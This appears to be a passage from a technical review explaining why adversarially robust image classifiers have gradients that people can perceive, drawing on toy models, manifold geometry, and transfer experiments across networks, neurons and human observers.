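v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c grows with the training budget. Take c = 0.009. The first variance barely changes, from 1 to 1.02, but the second rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. The weights become about (1, 0.1), and a step of length 1 along the new gradient moves both the network and people by about 1.

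| | Standard readout (1, 10) | Robust readout (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy after the worst change of size 0.1 | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Correlation with the human readout | 0.995 | Above 0.999 |
| Change in own output after a step of length 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Change in the human readout after the same step | 0.1 | 1 |

The robust readout is 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the standard readout, but its gradient is ten times as effective on people. The gain comes from putting less weight on the faint feature, which takes up nearly all of the standard readout's step, while the weight on the visible feature is no higher than before.

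The example assumes that people ignore the faint feature, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Adversarial training favours features whose differences between categories are large relative to the pixel budget. It makes a network more like people only if people also rely on such features. That is plausible, because an eye with noisy receptors can't make much use of a pattern that changes a hundredth as much as others, but it has to be tested by experiments on people.

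### Accurate models with misleading gradients

The example also matches a puzzling result from the monkey recordings, in which standard and robust networks predicted neurons' responses to photographs about equally well but differed greatly in how well they could be used to control those responses. The regression theory of Wang and colleagues explains this with a linear model. The model predicts the response to a photograph x from the product w · x, but designing an image to change the response means moving along w itself. If w is badly wrong only in directions along which photographs hardly vary, the model will still predict responses to photographs well, but images designed with it will be useless for changing those responses.

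When a weight is wrong by e, the average squared error of the predictions rises by e² times the variance of that weight's feature. In the example above, an error of 10 in the faint feature's weight adds 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, and an error of only 0.1 in the strong feature's weight adds the same amount. The data therefore determine the strong feature's weight about a hundred times more precisely.

These errors can occur even when a neuron ignores the faint feature. Suppose researchers fit the two weights for such a neuron by ordinary least squares to 1,000 photographs, with measurement noise of variance 1. The typical error in a weight is the noise's standard deviation divided by the product of the feature's standard deviation and √1,000, or about 0.03 for the strong feature and 3.2 for the faint one. The fitted model's gradient can therefore point mostly along the faint feature by chance alone.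 Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory to predict which weights will be inaccurate, given the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the neurons.

Ridge regression, described in the previous sections, penalises large weights on the network's internal features, not on pixels, so it does not necessarily prevent this. If the network strongly amplifies a faint pixel pattern, even a small weight on the resulting feature gives a steep gradient in pixel space. That may be why the choice of network matters so much even when the fitting method is the same.

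The theory also explains why some networks can't design effective images but can recognise effective ones made with other networks. In the example, a step of length 1 along the robust gradient raises the standard readout by about 2, which exaggerates the effect but is in the right direction. The standard readout fails only on images that vary mainly in the faint feature, which are the images its own gradient produces.

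In natural photographs, the directions with little variance are mostly fine detail, or high spatial frequencies. This fits the finding that the networks that failed at control tended to make fine-grained changes. The theory is a simplified account of how researchers fit models to neurons. Applying it to people's category reports goes further, but the two-feature example suggests that the same reasoning should hold.

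### Gradients that stay among natural images

Variance is a crude way to separate visible features from invisible ones. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) used geometry instead. Nearly every possible arrangement of pixels looks like noise, so natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space. Researchers often picture this part as a thin curved sheet, called the image manifold. Moving a short way along the sheet turns one natural image into another, for instance by making a dog's ears slightly longer, while moving off it adds patterns that don't occur in natural images.

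At any image, the network's gradient g has a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it, g(off). Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise u with the same variance in every direction, two ratios are equal:

average of [ f(x + u(off)) − f(x) ]² / average of [ f(x + u) − f(x) ]² = ‖g(off)‖² / ‖g‖²

The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity to noise comes from the part of the noise that leaves the sheet. The right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component off the sheet. If a network hardly responds to changes that leave the sheet, its gradient must therefore lie almost entirely along the sheet. The proof uses the fact that a small step u changes the output by the dot product g · u, where g is the gradient. Averaging the square of this change over all directions gives the squared length of g times the variance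 of the noise.

In the two-feature example, suppose the strong feature runs along the sheet and the faint one points off it. The share of the squared gradient that points off the sheet is 100/101, or 99%, for the standard readout and 0.01/1.01, or 1%, for the robust one.

The theorem describes two aspects of the same property, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training produces that property. The training penalises sensitivity equally in all directions, and the penalty contains no information about where the sheet is. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the training images supply that information. Sensitivity along the sheet helps the network tell categories apart, so reducing it raises the classification loss. Sensitivity off the sheet doesn't help classify natural images, so the penalty can remove it without raising that loss. They present this as an argument, not a proof.

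### The best possible classifier

Srinivas and colleagues also considered what the gradient of a perfect classifier would look like. A Bayes-optimal classifier is one that knows how likely every image is in each category, and so gives the true probability of each label. Its gradient for category i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σ(j) p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Each term ∇ log p(x | j), called a score, is the direction that makes the image a more typical member of category j. The gradient for the dog category is therefore the direction toward a more typical dog minus a weighted average of the directions toward all the candidate categories. All these directions run along the sheet, so the gradient does too. Anything unrelated to the category, such as a lawn in the background that is the same for all categories, contributes equally to the dog direction and the average and cancels out, so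 a perfect classifier's gradient would change the animal but not the lawn.

This seems to clash with the earlier example, where the most accurate classifier was the standard readout with the misleading gradient. Tsipras and colleagues had made the same point with a different toy problem, in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and a great many others are each only very weakly related to it. Together the weak features allow almost perfect accuracy, so any highly accurate classifier, even a Bayes-optimal one, has to use them. Such a classifier is not robust, because an attacker can reverse all the weak features with a small change to each.

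The two results are compatible because their perfect classifiers treat faint patterns differently. In the toy problems, the faint features are part of the natural images, so a perfect classifier uses them. Srinivas and colleagues define their perfect classifier using slightly perturbed images, because it would otherwise be undefined off the sheet. The added noise hides faint features. In the two-feature example, noise with a variance of 0.01 on each feature changes the best weights from (1, 10) to about (1, 0.1), which is the robust readout. So a robust network resembles the best classifier for slightly noisy images, and the amount of noise determines how faint a feature can be before the classifier should ignore it.

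### Three regimes of robustness

To test these ideas, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using several robust training methods at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to estimate 128 directions along the sheet at each image, out of 3,072. They then added noise along the sheet or off it and measured how much each network's output changed. They also compared the networks' gradients with scores from a diffusion model, using LPIPS to measure similarity.

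They describe three regimes:

- With weak robustness, the network is accurate but still quite sensitive to changes off the sheet, and its gradients look noisy.
- With "Bayes-aligned" robustness, sensitivity off the sheet has fallen while sensitivity along it has hardly changed. The network is still accurate, and its gradients most resemble the diffusion model's.
- With excessive robustness, the network also stops responding to changes along the sheet. Its accuracy drops sharply, and its gradients become less similar to the diffusion model's again.

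In another test, each handwritten digit had the letter "A" above or below it. The letter had nothing to do with the label. A robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. A standard network was also less sensitive to noise on the letter, but the difference was smaller.

This work had no human participants. The hypothesis is that gradients on the sheet are also the ones that look meaningful to people, and the evidence for it is LPIPS, an automatic score based on AlexNet. LPIPS was much too strict to be a good substitute for human judgments in the metamer experiments. The MIT results are therefore better evidence that robust gradients are visible to people, while this work offers a reason why they should be.

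Methods other than adversarial training can also produce such gradients. Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern when they penalised the length of the gradient directly or trained on images with random noise. In the metamer experiments, Feather and colleagues found that random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't bring the same benefit. These results don't necessarily conflict, because random noise changes a network's output far less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, so it would have to be much stronger to have a comparable effect on the weights.

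The link also works in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people. This made the classifiers significantly more robust, and robustness increased as the gradients became better aligned.

### Do the MIT training budgets fit these regimes?

The three robust guides in the MIT study may correspond to the three regimes, with a training budget of 1 as weak, 3 as Bayes-aligned and 10 as excessive. This is an interpretation, as neither group makes the comparison. It fits the finding that the budget of 3 worked best on people, for both disrupting and improving recognition.

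The match is weakest for the guide with a budget of 10. An excessively robust network should have clearly worse gradients, but in the targeted experiment this guide did about as well as the one with a budget of 3. A budget of 10 may be only slightly above the best value. Srinivas and colleagues also found excessive robustness only on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, where they used ready-made networks, the gradients kept improving as robustness increased.

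Budgets also cannot be carried over from small pictures to large ones. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values, about a twelfth as many as the MIT images, so the same L2 budget allows an average change per value 3.5 times as large. Measuring the MIT networks' sensitivity along the sheet and off it, at each training budget, would show which regime they are in.

### How much robust networks have in common

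If adversarial training removes fragile features and leaves a common set, robust networks of different designs should resemble one another. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found that they do. Ordinary comparisons overestimate how similar networks are, because features tend to occur together in photographs. Two networks may respond similarly to dogs even if one responds to ears and the other to fur. To avoid this, they altered an unrelated image until one network's internal activity matched its activity for a chosen photograph, much as in making a metamer. This adds only the features that the network uses. A second network will respond the same way only if it uses them too. By this test, similarity between designs was lower than researchers had thought, but it rose with robustness.

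*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gives networks of different designs highly similar invariances.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with more similarity measures and datasets. On ImageNet, the networks' internal activity did become more alike as the L2 training budget rose from 0 to 3. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category version of ImageNet, the same was true for images altered to contain one network's features, but mostly not for ordinary photographs.

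More surprisingly, the group found that robust networks agreed with each other less often than standard networks did about the category of ordinary photographs, and that agreement fell as the training budget rose. The cause seems to be the last stage, which turns internal features into category scores. When the group replaced that stage in the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the same features, agreement rose above that of the standard networks, even though the new classifiers were less accurate.

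This supports the earlier explanation of why robust networks can guide changes that people see yet disagree with people about ambiguous pictures. Networks can have similar features but combine them differently. If this happens between two robust networks trained on the same data, it can easily happen between a robust network and a person.

### A little robustness helps attacks transfer

Targeted attacks are a stricter test of what networks share, because the second network has to give the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s trained with different L2 budgets to alter 1,000 ImageNet photographs toward randomly chosen categories. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels and tested the images on other standard networks. The table shows how often four of those networks gave the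 target category, which would happen about 0.1% of the time by chance.

| Network tested | Standard guide | Guide with a training budget of 0.1 | Guide with a training budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captioned images) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

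Training with a budget of only 0.1, an average change of less than a tenth of a grey level per value, roughly doubled the success rate on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. For convolutional networks, success peaked near 0.1 and fell at larger budgets. Springer and colleagues suggest that more robust guides don't use many of the fragile features that standard networks rely on, so their perturbations don't change those features.

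They then tested the images on networks that had also been adversarially trained, with a budget of 3. Perturbations from the standard guide didn't transfer, and success increased substantially with the guide's robustness.

The best guide therefore depends on the system under attack. A slightly robust guide works best against a standard convolutional network, while a much more robust one works best against a robust network. In the MIT study, the standard guide had almost no effect on people, the guide with a budget of 1 had some effect, and the guide with a budget of 3 had the most. On this measure, people behave much more like a robust network than a standard one, as the theory predicts if people make little use of fragile features.

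### Transfer between models of the brain

McNeal and Ratan Murty ran a similar test, only in simulation, on models of the human brain fitted to scans as described earlier. For each model, they computed how changing each pixel affects the predicted responses of 50 voxels, then found the pixel patterns that affect those responses most. These patterns were almost unrelated across different standard models. They overlapped more across robust models, but the patterns for robust models overlapped only modestly with those for standard models.

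When each model could use as large a perturbation as it needed to reach a fixed effect, the robust models needed much larger changes, which were visible and made sense. Changes designed to raise the response of a face-selective area made pictures look more face-like, and those designed to lower a scene-selective area's response blurred or removed parts of the scene. These perturbations also shifted the predictions of other models, particularly other robust ones, more than random noise of the same size did.

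The comparison favours the robust models in one respect, because networks with the same design tend to resemble each other anyway. The robust models were all ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, whereas the 14 standard models included many different designs. The work by Jones and colleagues compares different designs, so it is better evidence that robustness itself increases similarity.

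### Coarse patterns are not enough

Robust networks' perturbations tend to be coarser and smoother than those from standard networks. The metamer experiments suggest that this is not the only reason people see them, and that not every method of keeping a network from using fine detail would work as well. In the smoothness control, a penalty on rough images made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as a robust network's.

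In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had become more robust in another way. An earlier project had trained the networks to classify images while matching scans of the human visual cortex, and those matched to later visual areas were harder to fool. Shao and colleagues measured how fine the detail was in each network's adversarial perturbations, using spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. Earlier research had found that people recognise objects mainly from a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles, or patterns that repeat every 4 to 8 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide.

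More robust networks had more of their perturbation in this "human channel" (rank correlation 0.98) and in very coarse patterns below 3.5 cycles (0.87), and less in the finest detail (−0.81). Taken alone, these correlations would suggest that perturbing the right frequencies explains the robustness.

The group then tested whether this was the cause. To push new networks toward using a chosen band of frequencies, they scrambled the patterns outside it in 30% or 50% of the training images. The networks did shift toward the chosen band, but pushing them toward the human channel made them less robust, and a stronger push reduced robustness further. Favouring coarse patterns made networks only modestly more robust, even though their shift in frequencies was much larger than that of the brain-matched networks. Favouring both bands together also reduced robustness. Almost none of these networks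 became more like the brain scans.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Using the right frequency band isn't enough for a network to pick out meaningful patterns, because a dog's outline and a meaningless blotch can have the same frequencies. These experiments measured robustness and similarity to brain scans and didn't test whether people could see the networks' perturbations, but they do weaken the idea that robust guides work simply because they avoid fine detail.

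### Was the standard network fooled too early?

A sceptic might object that the comparison is unfair to standard networks, because a tiny perturbation is enough to change their answer. If that change already meets the search's goal, nothing pushes the search to add anything visible, even if the network has learned what a crab looks like.

The evidence is mostly against this. Tsipras and colleagues changed images using standard and robust networks with the same large budget, an L2 size of 40 on Restricted ImageNet. They raised the loss for the correct label, which can keep growing long after the network's answer has changed. The standard network's images still looked like noisy versions of the originals. The animal recognition experiment in *L-WISE* used a budget of 20 and raised a logit, which has no upper limit. The standard network's changes had a negligible effect on people.

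The objection is fair where researchers matched the effect on the network instead of the size of the change, as McNeal and Ratan Murty did in their second test. The standard models reached the required effect with such small changes that people had little chance of seeing a difference. In the two-feature example, a step along the robust gradient changes what people see ten times as much as a step of equal length along the standard one. If each step instead stops when the network's own output has changed by 1, the ratio is a hundred, because the standard network reaches that point in a tenth of the distance.

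A standard network may also contain the features people use, as the sceptic says. In the example, both readouts give the visible feature a weight of 1. Networks whose own images fail to control neurons can still pick out images that succeed, so they must have some of the relevant information. Jones and colleagues found that the representations of robust networks overlap with those of many standard networks, though not equally in both directions. Adversarial training may therefore work largely by removing competing features, so that the gradient leads to useful features the network already had.

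### Partial overlap may be enough

A perturbation can work on people even if they share only some of the network's features. Suppose a robust network gives equal weight to two features, and people use just one of them. A step of length 1 along the network's gradient moves each feature by 1/√2, or about 0.71. People would respond 71% as strongly as they would to a perturbation of the same length designed for them, although half of the squared change is in the feature they ignore.

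The MIT results are consistent with an even larger mismatch. As explained earlier, the factor of two between people and the surrogate network could reflect an angle of about 60 degrees between the directions each is most sensitive to. Only a quarter of the gradient's squared length would lie in the direction that matters to people. The network and people could therefore differ in most of what they respond to, and image changes within a budget of 30 could still alter what people report.

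Transfer experiments between networks show that this kind of partial overlap is common. Images made with Springer and colleagues' slightly robust ResNet-50 fooled every standard network they tested more often than images made with a standard ResNet-50 did, though only slightly more often for DenseNet-121. They infer that the slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every network, even though no standard network overlaps much with all the others. Successful transfer from one guide to two systems therefore doesn't show that the two systems are alike.

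Fragile and visible features may not be fully separate either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small, highly predictive parts of objects that people also use to recognize them, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A standard network might then respond to a trace of whiskers too faint for people to notice, while a robust network needs whiskers strong enough to see. In that case, adversarial training would change how much evidence a network needs as well as which features it uses, and standard networks would differ from people partly in degree.
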